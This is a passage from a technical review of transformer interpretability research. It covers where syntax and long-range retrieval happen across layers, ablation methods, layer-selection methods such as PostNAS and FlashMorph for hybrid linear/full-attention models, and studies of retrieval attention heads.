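Much of the early research on this question used BERT, a 2018 transformer in which each token can attend to tokens on both sides. In 2019, Jawahar and colleagues found syntactic features in BERT's lower layers and semantic features in its higher layers, and argued that BERT also learns long-range features in the higher layers.

In the same year, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion about distance. They measured how strongly each input token xᵢ influences the vector eⱼ that the model has computed for position j after a given layer:

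c(i, j) = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The influence of input token xᵢ on eⱼ is the size of the change in eⱼ for a small change in xᵢ, divided by the sum of these sizes over all input tokens. Immediate neighbours had more influence in the first layers than in later ones. The influence of tokens more than ten positions away was greatest in the deepest layers, but nearby tokens still supplied most of the context at every depth.

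These results provide little evidence about retrieval over thousands of tokens. The texts had 26 to 92 tokens, so even the tokens that counted as distant would fit inside a small sliding window. The measure is also cumulative. If layer 3 retrieves information from a distant token, that information stays in the residual stream and still counts as influence after layer 10. The measured influence of distant tokens can therefore be greatest in late layers even if an earlier layer retrieved the information.

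Attention weights show how far back each head attends, but Brunner and colleagues also proved that different weights can produce exactly the same output. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If a text has more tokens than these vectors have dimensions, some of the vectors are combinations of others, and weight can shift between them without changing the sum. With T tokens and d dimensions, there are at least T − d − 1 independent ways to do this, which is 9,871 for 10,000 tokens and 128 dimensions. Attention weights can therefore suggest which layers work locally, but an ablation is needed to test this.

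Recent results contradict the simple version of the older view, that only late layers handle long-range information. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a hybrid with full attention in its second half found 42.5% of needles in 8,000 tokens, compared with 78.1% for one with evenly spaced full-attention layers. Five of the seven layers they selected by score in Qwen3-1.7B are in the first half of the model. Apart from the first two layers, those that matter most for lookup in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are mostly in the middle and the third quarter, and the last six rank low.

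Most of the evidence on syntax is still indirect, although earlier reviews placed much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformers, only 19% of which intervene in the model. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and English dominates.

Many other studies use probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a feature, such as whether a noun is plural, from a layer's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but as Graichen and colleagues point out, the model may not use it to predict the next word.

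### Attention that carries grammatical information

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) combined probing with ablation on two small models, GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers). They tested subject-verb agreement, as in "the farmers that the taxi driver admires are", and reflexive pronouns, as in "the consultants that the parents loved doubted themselves". In both tests, the model has to use whether an earlier noun is singular or plural and ignore another noun in between.

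The method works on one attention or feed-forward sublayer at a time:

1. It searches for a small set of neurons whose combined output separates singular from plural nouns.
2. It removes those neurons and leaves the rest of the model intact.
3. It tests whether the model still gives the correct word, such as "are" or "themselves", a higher probability than the incorrect one.
4. It repeats the test with five random sets of equally many neurons from the rest of the sublayer.

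In GPT-2 Small, removing the neurons in layer 6's attention did the most harm for both agreement and reflexive pronouns. Removing the random sets did no harm. The effect also appeared in sentences with two distracting nouns, although the search used sentences with only one. In GPT-2 Medium, the attention sublayer of layer 7 mattered most for reflexive pronouns, but Lepori and colleagues found no corresponding set of neurons for agreement.

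The feed-forward sublayers provide further support, because they work on each position separately and can use the noun's number at the verb or pronoun only after attention has brought it there. In GPT-2 Small, they distinguished singular from plural much better after layer 6. GPT-2 Medium showed the same pattern for reflexive pronouns from layer 7 onward. The decisive transfer of number therefore seems to happen near the middle of the smaller model and about a third of the way through the larger one, not in the first layers.

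Probing alone would not have singled out these layers, because it could read grammatical number correctly from neurons in most attention sublayers. The comparison with random sets also makes it unlikely that the ablation just damaged the layer in general. But the experiment did not test any other ability, such as lookup, so it does not show that the neurons are selective for syntax.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) strengthened or weakened a few attention heads in Pythia 1B and measured the effect on BLiMP. The heads came from an analysis of filler-gap sentences, such as "I know what the lawyer found", where "what" is the object of "found" but comes before it. Changing the heads' strength also affected performance on other kinds of filler-gap sentences. It improved subject-verb agreement too, but only where a phrase or clause separated the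 subject from the verb. The heads may therefore carry grammatical information across intervening words in general. These distances are short enough for even a small attention window to cover.

### Feed-forward sublayers and depth

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the recent experiment closest to a layer ablation on minimal pairs, in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They selected the 1% of neurons in each feed-forward sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B whose values were furthest from a normal distribution. Whenever one of these neurons had a negative value before the sublayer's nonlinear step, they set it to zero.

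As their main control for general damage, they applied the same change to the neurons whose values were closest to a normal distribution, adding neurons until perplexity had risen by the same amount. In the Llama model this took about 40% of the neurons. Changing the selected 1% caused a large drop on BLiMP and on a second set of minimal pairs, while the control left grammar largely intact. On eight tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge, the control raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the selected neurons. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the only exception.

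This is a double dissociation between grammar and other abilities at equal perplexity. The results for individual words also fit this pattern. In the Llama model, the selected neurons mattered more than the control for predicting articles, punctuation and auxiliary verbs, but not nouns, main verbs or adjectives. A similar control would be useful for whole layers. A researcher could bypass a suspected retrieval layer, separately weaken another layer until perplexity rises by the same amount, and compare how much lookup accuracy falls in each case.

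Kong and colleagues divided the Llama model into eight groups of four layers and ablated the selected neurons in one group at a time. The effects were strongest in the early layers, and small errors built up with depth. This supports the older claim that syntax is handled early, but the experiment changed only feed-forward sublayers, so it can't identify which layers' attention carries grammatical information. Ablating neurons in early layers also tends to do more harm on any test, as does ablating whole early layers.

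Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, found the opposite pattern with a different task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rewrite sentences, such as turning "She can swim" into "Can she swim?" or an active sentence into a passive one. They then set the output of one attention head or one feed-forward sublayer at a time to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. About 38% of the total effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Feed-forward sublayers accounted for 65% of the total and attention heads for 35%.

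An even distribution would have put 25% of the effect in the last quarter of the layers, so the concentration there is moderate, and most of the effect came from earlier layers. The correct token's probability, read directly from the intermediate vectors, was close to zero before layer 20. But a model can compute the structure of a sentence long before it predicts a particular word. The task also requires copying most of the words from the original sentence, so it mixes syntax with short-range retrieval.

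The comparison between attention and feed-forward sublayers is also uneven, because the ablation removed the whole output of each feed-forward sublayer but only one attention head at a time. If several heads can do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect, and the 35% underestimates their joint contribution.

| Study | Model | What the researchers ablated | Where the effect was largest |
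|---|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | selected neurons in one sublayer | attention in layer 6 of 12 |
| Lepori and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | selected neurons in one sublayer | attention in layer 7 of 24 (reflexive pronouns only) |
| Kong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | negative values of 1% of feed-forward neurons | early layers |
| Chen, Miller and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | one head or feed-forward sublayer at a time | late layers, moderately |

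The results differ partly because the researchers tested different steps. Recognising each token's part of speech, passing a noun's number to the verb and producing a rewritten sentence all involve syntax, but they may happen at different depths. The evidence therefore doesn't identify a single syntax region that researchers could exclude when looking for retrieval layers.

### Can syntax be separated at all?

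Some ablations suggest that models have components that specialise in grammar. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared normal grammar, which depends on how words group into phrases, with invented grammars that depend only on word order. The components important for each type of grammar were largely separate in larger models and overlapped more in smaller ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found that the most important units for one kind of agreement tend to be important for other kinds too, which would be unlikely if the model had just memorised each construction.

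Other results suggest weaker separation. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for internal features that detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating such a feature should strongly affect ungrammatical sentences and leave grammatical ones almost unchanged. This rarely happened, and the effects were often about as large on grammatical sentences as on ungrammatical ones. The paper concludes that models contain information about grammatical errors, but that these ablations cannot cleanly separate it from the general representation of a sentence.

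*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) removed from the internal vectors either the part shared by sentences with the same structure or the part shared by sentences with the same meaning. Removing the shared meaning hardly affected how similar the vectors of sentences with the same structure were, but removing the shared structure made the vectors of sentences with the same meaning clearly less similar, especially in the central layers. This concerns what the vectors contain, not what the model can still do, but it suggests that an ablation in the middle of a model can easily affect both grammar and meaning.

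None of these studies bypasses each layer's attention in turn and measures performance on both lookup and minimal pairs. Even that test could miss specialisation inside a layer. If one attention head copies distant details and another passes on whether a nearby noun is singular or plural, bypassing their layer harms both abilities, even though each head handles only one of them.

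## Why single-layer scores miss layers that work together

Removing one layer at a time can't reveal a layer that has a backup. Suppose layers A and B can each copy the needle on their own. Removing only one leaves the other to copy it, so retrieval doesn't drop. Both layers therefore score zero, even though removing them together destroys retrieval.

Two layers can also form a chain. Suppose the prompt contains "X1 = 48213", then "X2 = X1" thousands of tokens later, and ends with a question about the value of X2. One layer fetches "X1", and a later layer uses it to fetch "48213". Removing either layer breaks the chain, so single-layer scores count the same 96 points twice, once for each layer.

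| Layers with full attention | Either layer is enough | Both layers are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 96% | 96% |
| only A | 96% | 0% |
| only B | 96% | 0% |
| neither | 0% | 0% |
| *Score of each layer by removal* | 0 | 96 |
| *Score of each layer by restoration* | 96 | 0 |

Restoration, which starts with full attention in neither layer, reverses the scores. The following difference measures how far two layers depart from simple addition:

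interaction = M(A and B) − M(only A) − M(only B) + M(neither)

It is −96 points for the two backups, +96 for the chain and zero for layers whose contributions add up.

These errors are serious in a hybrid with only a few full-attention layers. Selecting layers by removal may drop both A and B because each looks dispensable. Selecting them by restoration may keep both backups, although the second adds nothing, or drop both halves of a chain. Greedy removal handles both backups and chains because it rescores the remaining layers after every conversion. Once A is gone, B's score rises to 96. But greedy removal never reverses an early mistake, and in the Llama model that Li and colleagues converted, it chose much worse layers than restoration.

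### Self-repair in real models

Language models compensate for ablations, an effect known as self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated single attention layers and found that later layers made up for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found the same for single attention heads in several model families, but the repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. In an example closer to retrieval, the lookup in Qwen3.5-9B, the answers stayed correct after layer 19 had almost stopped attending to the right entry. In a real model, a layer with a backup will therefore usually score too low, but not exactly zero.

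Ostapenko, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Super Apriel*, found signs of interaction without removing anything. They trained a 48-layer model in which every layer can use full attention, a sliding window or one of two linear mechanisms. They then tested many combinations and fitted a formula that predicts the quality of each one:

predicted quality = Σᵢ V(choice in layer i) + Σᵢ W(choices in layers i and i + 1)

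The first sum treats the layers as independent, and the second adds a correction for every pair of neighbours. The fitting procedure penalises unnecessary terms but still kept the pair terms, so the effects of neighbouring layers do not simply add up. This is indirect evidence about retrieval, because quality here meant the probability the model gave to worked solutions of mathematics problems. The formula also leaves out distant pairs, such as a layer that prepares a query and one that uses it ten layers later.

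### Choosing a set of layers

A designer who can afford K full-attention layers in a model with L layers needs the best set, which need not consist of the K best individual layers. If Score(I) is the accuracy of the finished hybrid with full attention in the set I, the problem is to find

I* = argmax Score(I), over all sets I that contain exactly K of the L layers

For a 28-layer model that keeps seven full-attention layers, there are

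28! / (7! × 21!) = 1,184,040

possible sets. Lan and colleagues train each finished hybrid on about 2 billion tokens, so training all of them would take more than 2,000 trillion. Even a one-second test of each set, without any retraining, would take two weeks. The same test would take three years for nine layers out of 36 and about 2,200 years for 12 out of 48.

Testing every pair of layers in a 28-layer model takes only 378 runs. That would reveal the two layers in the example that back each other up, but if three layers could each do the job, removing any two would still not hurt retrieval. Researchers have therefore developed methods that test or learn whole combinations of layers.

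### PostNAS: one network with all the options

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search procedure called PostNAS. It starts from a trained transformer, freezes the feed-forward sublayers and adds a linear alternative to every attention sublayer. Each training step picks one of the available paths at random and trains the resulting network to match the original model's internal vectors. After training on 50 billion tokens, this single network can run with any combination of full and linear attention, so new combinations can be tested without further training.

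They then use beam search, which builds combinations step by step and keeps several of the best at each step. With a beam of ten, the search would first test each layer alone, keep the ten best, and extend each with every other layer. If A and B are backups for each other, adding B to a set that already contains A doesn't help, so the search moves on to another layer. The search can still miss a chain if neither half looks useful enough alone to stay in the beam.

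Gu and colleagues found that different tasks depend on different layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, only two layers were critical for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and two or three for retrieval. A layer that mattered for one did not necessarily matter for the other. Mathematics had a more complicated pattern, but most of the layers it needed were among the most important for MMLU or retrieval.

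This comparison comes from the trained network, but it uses full attention in only one layer at a time and linear attention in all the others. Like restoration, it can therefore miss layers that matter only in combination, and some of the layers that seem unimportant may be among them.

The finished 2-billion-parameter Jet-Nemotron has full attention in layers 15 and 20, chosen for retrieval, and sliding-window attention in layers 21 and 22, chosen for MMLU. Gu and colleagues think that multiple-choice questions need softmax attention mainly to match the model's knowledge to one of the listed options, which are nearby in the text. Layers 20 and 21 are adjacent, so the two abilities are not in distant parts of this model.

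A hybrid with only two full-attention layers averaged 74.2% on FDA, SWDE and SQuAD, compared with 72.4% for the original transformer. The gain came entirely from SQuAD, where the score rose from 48.1% to 56.6%. The hybrid did slightly worse on the two extraction tests, by 2.4 points on FDA and 0.6 on SWDE. It had 400 billion tokens of further training and a stronger linear mechanism, so the result is better evidence of what a hybrid can learn than of where the original model retrieves.

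### FlashMorph: a gate in every layer

FlashMorph, which Lan and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces the search with a small optimisation problem. It begins with linear branches that have learned to imitate the attention sublayers of the original model. Each layer then receives a gate α between 0 and 1, which mixes the outputs of its two branches:

H_mix = α H_full + (1 − α) H_lin

All gates start at 1, which is the original model. Training changes only these gates, one number per layer, to minimise

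Loss = (1/L) Σₗ ‖H_mix − H_full‖² + λ Σₗ αₗ

The squared distance is averaged over the answer tokens. The first term keeps the mixed output close to that of full attention, and the second penalizes the use of full attention, with λ = 0.1. When training ends, the K layers with the largest gates keep full attention and the others become fully linear.

The training data are web documents of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, each with ten hidden passkeys. Each passkey is a random sequence of 32 code words such as "lima" and "charlie", and the model has to reproduce all ten passkeys at the end. Lan and colleagues chose this task because predicting ordinary text depends mostly on nearby words and reveals little about long-range retrieval.

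They describe the method as a joint optimisation that accounts for dependence between layers. The details in their follow-up paper cast doubt on this. Lan and colleagues explain there that both branches of every layer receive the internal vectors of the original model, not the mixed output of the layer below. A change to one gate then has no effect on any other layer, and the loss splits into a separate problem for each one. If d is the squared distance between a layer's linear and full outputs, that layer contributes

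(1 − α)² d / L + λα

This is smallest at α = 1 − λL / (2d), or at α = 0 if that value is negative. In a model with 28 layers, the best gate is 0.9 for d = 14, 0.5 for d = 2.8 and 0 for any d up to 1.4. FlashMorph therefore ranks the layers by how badly each linear branch imitates full attention on the passkey tokens. All the gates train at the same time, but each still amounts to a single-layer score, so two layers that back each other up could both get large gates.

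### Results and costs

FlashMorph nevertheless chose good layers for Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows results on RULER's hardest single-needle test, in which the answer is a long random identifier hidden among essays. All the hybrids had seven full-attention layers, used Lightning Attention in the others, and received the same final training. The last two columns show the resources used to choose the layers.

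| How the layers were chosen | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | Training tokens | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMorph | 96.6% | 73.2% | 20 million | 2.1 |
| PostNAS | 56.4% | 57.6% | 50 billion | 2,561 |
| HALO score | 86.4% | 52.8% | 234 million | 15.4 |
| Even spacing | 58.6% | 27.8% | none | none |
| Restoration | 22.8% | 3.8% | 20 billion | 1,072 |

FlashMorph beat the HALO score by a large margin, 20 points, and needed about a seventh of the GPU time. But these needle scores vary for reasons other than the choice of layers. For example, the evenly spaced hybrid scored higher at 256,000 tokens than at 128,000, where it scored 16.4%.

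The figure of 20 billion tokens for restoration assumes the full training for every layer, while Li and colleagues give 5–6 billion for their selection. FlashMorph uses far fewer than either, at 20 million. That count excludes the 320 million tokens that first train the linear branches, but the finished hybrid needs that training anyway.

Restoration looks especially bad here because Lightning Attention is a weak substitute. With Gated DeltaNet in the same model, the layers chosen by restoration averaged 69.6% on FDA, SWDE and SQuAD, while FlashMorph's averaged 70.2%. The gap, which was 69 points on one test, is less than one point with a better linear mechanism and more natural documents.

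FlashMorph's advantage also varies with the size of the model. On the same needle test at 256,000 tokens, the results were:

| Model | Even spacing | HALO score | FlashMorph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2% | 32.4% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.8% | 52.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 50.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.6% | 0.8% | 18.2% |

In the smallest model, selecting layers by HALO score worked better than FlashMorph at both 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. On an easier needle test at 256,000 tokens, FlashMorph's hybrid found only 11.0% of the needles, fewer than the hybrid with evenly spaced layers. Even in Qwen3-1.7B, the hybrid selected by HALO score found more needles on this test at the same length, 95.2% against FlashMorph's 88.2%.

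The clearest exception is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. FlashMorph leads for this model in the table, but at 32,000 tokens it found 32.6% of the hardest needles, compared with 55.2% for even spacing. On the easier test, it lost to the HALO score at every length from 32,000 tokens up, by 24 to 40 points at lengths under 256,000. Yet the same FlashMorph hybrid did best on average at extracting facts from real documents. A single needle test is therefore a poor way to decide which method finds a model's retrieval layers.

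### FlashMorph2: testing whole hybrids

FlashMorph2, Lan and colleagues' successor to that method, does let layers affect one another. Each layer has a score φ. At every training step, the method adds random noise to the scores and uses full attention in the K layers with the highest noisy scores. Each layer of the resulting hybrid takes its input from the hybrid's previous layer, so an error in layer 3 changes what layer 20 receives. The loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and training updates the model's weights along with the scores.

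The choice between full and linear attention is all or nothing, so it has no ordinary gradient. FlashMorph2 uses an approximation. Let uⱼ be the estimated change in the loss when layer j moves towards full attention, and ū a weighted average of these changes over all layers. The gradient for the score of layer j is

sⱼ (uⱼ − ū)

where sⱼ is largest for layers whose selection is most uncertain. A layer's score rises only if full attention there reduces the loss by more than it does in the average layer. The layers thus compete for the K places.

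This should help with both invented cases. If a sampled hybrid already contains A, adding its backup B can reduce the loss very little, so once A is ahead, B tends to fall behind. In a chain, A is useful only when B is present. Restoration never tests A with B present, but with seven of 28 places, about a quarter of the sampled hybrids contain B at the start, so A can receive credit in those.

The layers chosen for Qwen3-1.7B with Lightning Attention show what difference this can make:

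| Method | Full-attention layers | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 47.6% |
| FlashMorph2 | 6, 11, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21 | 69.4% |

The sets share four layers. Replacing layers 18, 22 and 24 with 6, 11 and 17 raised the score by 22 points, with the same final training. Several of the later layers may do similar work, so each looks valuable when it is the only one with full attention. But a weak substitute can also distort single-layer scores, even when no layers are redundant. Researchers could test these explanations by restoring layers 18 and 22 separately and together, and checking whether restoring the second still improves the score.

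With Gated DeltaNet, FlashMorph2 chose the same seven layers as before, and restoration chose six of them. The sets differed only in that FlashMorph2 chose layer 17 and restoration chose layer 18. FlashMorph2's set scored 74.5% on RULER, and restoration's scored 71.7%. Layer 17 ranks only 19th of 28 by restoration, so it may be useful mainly in combination with other layers. The overlap also means that, with a good substitute, single-layer scores can find most of a set that works well together.

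One experiment supports using complete hybrids to select layers. Lan and colleagues tested a version of the method that let the weights adapt but gave every layer the original model's internal vectors. This version put all seven full-attention layers among the last eight layers of the model, and the resulting hybrid scored 44.9% on RULER, far below the 67.5% for even spacing. It can't detect how errors in the early linear layers accumulate through later layers.

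FlashMorph2 took between 0.7 and 3.6 GPU hours for models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, about twice as long as FlashMorph on the same hardware. It had the highest average RULER score in all six combinations of two model sizes and three linear mechanisms, scoring an average of 2.4 points higher than FlashMorph.

Its gains do not extend to every task. On variable tracking, which is itself a chain, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid of Qwen3-1.7B scored 58.8%, below the 66.8% for FlashMorph and the 68.1% for restoration. On the test whose haystack consists entirely of other needles, it scored 12.8%, the highest among the six ways of choosing layers but far below the original model's 98.4%. Choosing a better set of seven layers to keep full attention does not make up for losing it in the other 21.

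### Generic text or retrieval data

The studies also disagree about which text to use when choosing layers. Li and colleagues conclude that restoration on ordinary web text works better than scores from specialised recall tasks. Lan and colleagues report the opposite for FlashMorph. In Qwen3-0.6B, choosing layers with passkeys instead of web text raised the RULER score from 61.6% to 64.7% with Gated DeltaNet and from 57.2% to 59.0% with GLA.

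The first comparison changes the scoring method as well as the data. Li and colleagues bypassed layers to obtain the recall scores, but restored and retrained them to obtain the scores on web text. The recall scores may have done worse only because of the bypass. When both sets of scores came from bypassing layers, the results favoured retrieval data too, since the hybrids based on recall tasks retrieved better than those based on perplexity.

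FlashMorph's comparison keeps the basic method but changes the training signal as well as the text. With passkeys, the gates learn from the internal vectors at the answer tokens, whereas with web text they learn from next-token prediction. Part of the gain may come from using only the tokens where the model is copying. The gain is also modest, and details of training and testing can matter more than the choice of data. The same seven layers of Qwen3-0.6B with Gated DeltaNet scored 64.7% in the first FlashMorph paper and 60.3% in the second.

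Much of the remaining disagreement probably arises because the methods start from different models. Restoration starts from an all-linear model, whose main weakness is probably exact recall, so it can identify a retrieval layer even with web text. FlashMorph starts from the intact model and compares the branches layer by layer, before the linear branches have learned to work together. On web text, many of the differences it measures may be unrelated to distant copying, so passkeys help it find the relevant ones.

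The quality of the substitute also matters. On RULER, restoration with web text does better than the HALO score, which uses retrieval tests, when the substitute is Gated DeltaNet, but worse when it is Lightning Attention. Which kind of data works better therefore depends on the rest of the method.

Selecting layers by their effect on a task that needs little retrieval can lead to a very different choice of layers. Ostapenko and colleagues selected layers by their effect on mathematics, and one of the fast versions of their model had no full attention. After further training, that version kept 97% of the original's average score in mathematics but only 81% across all tasks, and retrieval was among the abilities that declined.

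FlashMorph2 shows that selecting layers does not require explicit retrieval data. It selects them using ordinary web text, in sequences of fewer than 4,096 tokens, and still has higher average RULER scores than the passkey-trained FlashMorph. Its training signal includes adaptation and errors passed between layers, which may matter more than the text. Passkeys might improve it further, but Lan and colleagues do not report a version trained on them.

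## The attention heads that do the retrieving

An attention sublayer consists of many heads, and bypassing it removes them all at once. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer. If one of its layers has a high retrieval score, all 32 heads may contribute a little, or one may do all the copying. Researchers test the heads individually to tell these cases apart.

### Heads that copy from the needle

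Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the term retrieval head for an attention head that looks at the distant token being copied while the model writes it. They detect these heads with needle tests. Each time the model writes a token of the needle, a head earns a point if its largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. Its retrieval score is

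score = points earned / number of tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "behind the green garden shed", counted as five tokens. Two invented heads attend most to these positions:

| Token the model writes | Head A attends most to | Head B attends most to |
|---|---|---|
| behind | "behind" in the needle | first token of the text |
| the | "the" in another sentence | "the" in the needle |
| green | "green" in the needle | first token of the text |
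| garden | "garden" in the needle | first token of the text |
| shed | "green" in the needle | first token of the text |

Head A scores 3/5 = 0.6 and head B scores 1/5 = 0.2. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. They placed the needle at ten depths in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, so a head that only completes recent phrases would score close to zero.

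In models from four families (Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen), only about 3–6% of the heads passed the threshold, and 45–73% scored exactly zero.

Ablation confirmed that retrieval depends on the high-scoring heads. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, lowered needle accuracy below 50% in every model, while masking other heads at random had a much weaker effect. With only the strongest heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich the needle recommended but omit the park where one should eat it. With more masked, the model made up a fluent but wrong answer, such as going to the beach.

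### How fixed the set of heads is

Fine-tuning hardly changes which heads do the retrieving. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of a base model and those of its chat or long-context version. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. This is only weak evidence that retrieval heads sit at different depths in different families, because the correlation compares heads by their exact position, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

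The set of active heads varies with the text. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain phrases. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that scores also fluctuate strongly from one generated token to the next, and that retrieval involves more heads than a fixed list of the top 20. A head with a low average score may therefore be important for a particular token.

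Which heads matter also depends on the task. *PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most in recall tasks, but that other heads are important for other kinds of work. *DySCO* (2026) selects heads by a different rule, which measures how much attention flows from the question to the context in realistic long-text tasks and does not require the attended token to match the one the model writes.

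### Scoring a head by what it adds to the answer

The original score can miss heads that retrieve the needle because it considers only the largest attention weight. A head that puts 45% of its weight on the first token of the text and 40% on the right needle token gets no credit. Yet most of that head's output may come from the needle, because the first token usually has a small value vector.

The score also ignores what the head adds to the residual stream. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure this directly with a method they call LOCOS. For position j in the text, let αⱼ be the head's attention weight, vⱼ the value and W the head's output matrix. Let u be the vector that the model compares with its final internal vector to score the correct token. The head's contribution to that score from position j is

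φⱼ = αⱼ · (u · W vⱼ)

LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has n of the N tokens, the score is

S = Σ φⱼ (needle) − n / (N − n) · Σ φⱼ (all other positions)

averaged over the tokens of correct answers. Suppose a needle of 20 tokens in a 2,000-token text contributes 1.3 in total, and the other 1,980 positions contribute 9.9. Scaled to 20 tokens, the rest contributes 0.1, so S is 1.2. The subtraction removes the contribution of heads that favour the answer wherever they look.

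Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki", a character whom the needle connects with the tower. One head gives the tower 30% of its attention but adds almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while the other gives it only 8% and raises the score by 1.3. A head can raise the score for "Yuki" by attending to the tower if an earlier layer has already copied the name to the tower's position.

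They tested the method by ablating heads in six models and measuring performance on *NOLIMA*, the needle benchmark whose questions share no words with the needle. They replaced each selected head's query with a fixed average, so the head could no longer adapt its attention to the question. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads ablated. ROUGE-L measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1.

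| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| *No ablation* | 0.401 |
| Original retrieval score, measured on *NOLIMA* | 0.337 |
| Original retrieval score, measured on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Attention weights, needle compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. About half of LOCOS's advantage over the original score comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, since attention weights alone reach 0.148 with that comparison. The other half comes from measuring what the head adds, but this second gain does not appear in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention weights did more damage (leaving a score of 0.118) than ablating 20 chosen by LOCOS (0.369).

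Removing heads that favour the correct token must lower that token's score, which could make the method circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated heads whose contributions were equally large but came mostly from outside the needle, and performance stayed near the baseline. The ability to do arithmetic and answer questions about known facts also remained after they ablated the LOCOS heads. But those questions are short, so the results cannot rule out that the ablation damages long-text processing in general.

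Ablating the LOCOS heads also harmed ordinary needle retrieval in five of the six models, though less than it harmed performance on *NOLIMA*, so the heads are not used only for indirect questions.

In the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, LOCOS mostly selects heads in late layers, while the original score also finds some in early and middle layers. The method could partly explain this difference, because its formula counts only what a head adds directly to the final vector. A head in layer 10 that affects the answer through layer 20 scores low. Activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another, also ranked heads in the upper layers highest, but in Qwen3-8B the two methods shared only two of their top ten heads. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the selected heads as jointly important rather than individually essential.

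### Gathering and aggregating

A head that finds the right position still depends on what earlier layers have stored there. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe retrieval as two steps in two different layers. Suppose the prompt contains a list with the line "scallops: 84":

1. A gather head collects the content of the line at the line break that ends it. The vector there now represents both "scallops" and "84".
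2. In a later layer, an aggregate head looks from the end of the prompt at all the line breaks and takes most of its content from the one that matches the question.

They found the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU. Because the model has to answer with the letter of an option, it must find out which letter stands beside the right one. They removed layers from the end of the model until accuracy was about to collapse, which left layers 0 to 17. In layers 16 and 17 they then kept only one attention head each:

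| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge tests without letters |
|---|---|---|
| head 22 in layer 16, head 24 in layer 17 | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| only head 24 in layer 17 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| only head 22 in layer 16 | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Both heads are necessary, since guessing gives 25%. Another test restricted the gather head to attending within each answer option, and the aggregate head to attending to the last tokens of the options. Accuracy did not change, which is good evidence that the heads do what the two-step account describes.

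The total collapse depends on the pruning, which had removed possible substitutes for these heads. In the complete model, removing the gather head lowered accuracy on a lookup among 20 pairs from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head, in layer 17, lowered it to 62%. This drop of more than 20 points from removing one head is another reason not to conclude from the flat lookup profile of Song and colleagues that the middle layers of this model do not retrieve.

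The two-step account also helps explain conflicting results on MMLU. Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads in a Mistral model and saw little effect on MMLU when the model answered directly. Bick and colleagues disabled 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 38.1%, while the average on knowledge tests fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. The two studies used different models, but they also chose heads differently. Bick and colleagues chose theirs by how much ablating them hurt key-value lookup. An aggregate head that attends to a line break and adds the letter "B" earns no points under the original retrieval score, because the token it attends to differs from the token written.

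### What two steps mean for a layer profile

Gathering needs only a short attention range, while aggregating needs access to the whole text. A gather head could therefore explain why a layer ranks high by bypass and low by restoration. Layer 1 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranks this way, but nobody has shown that it gathers.

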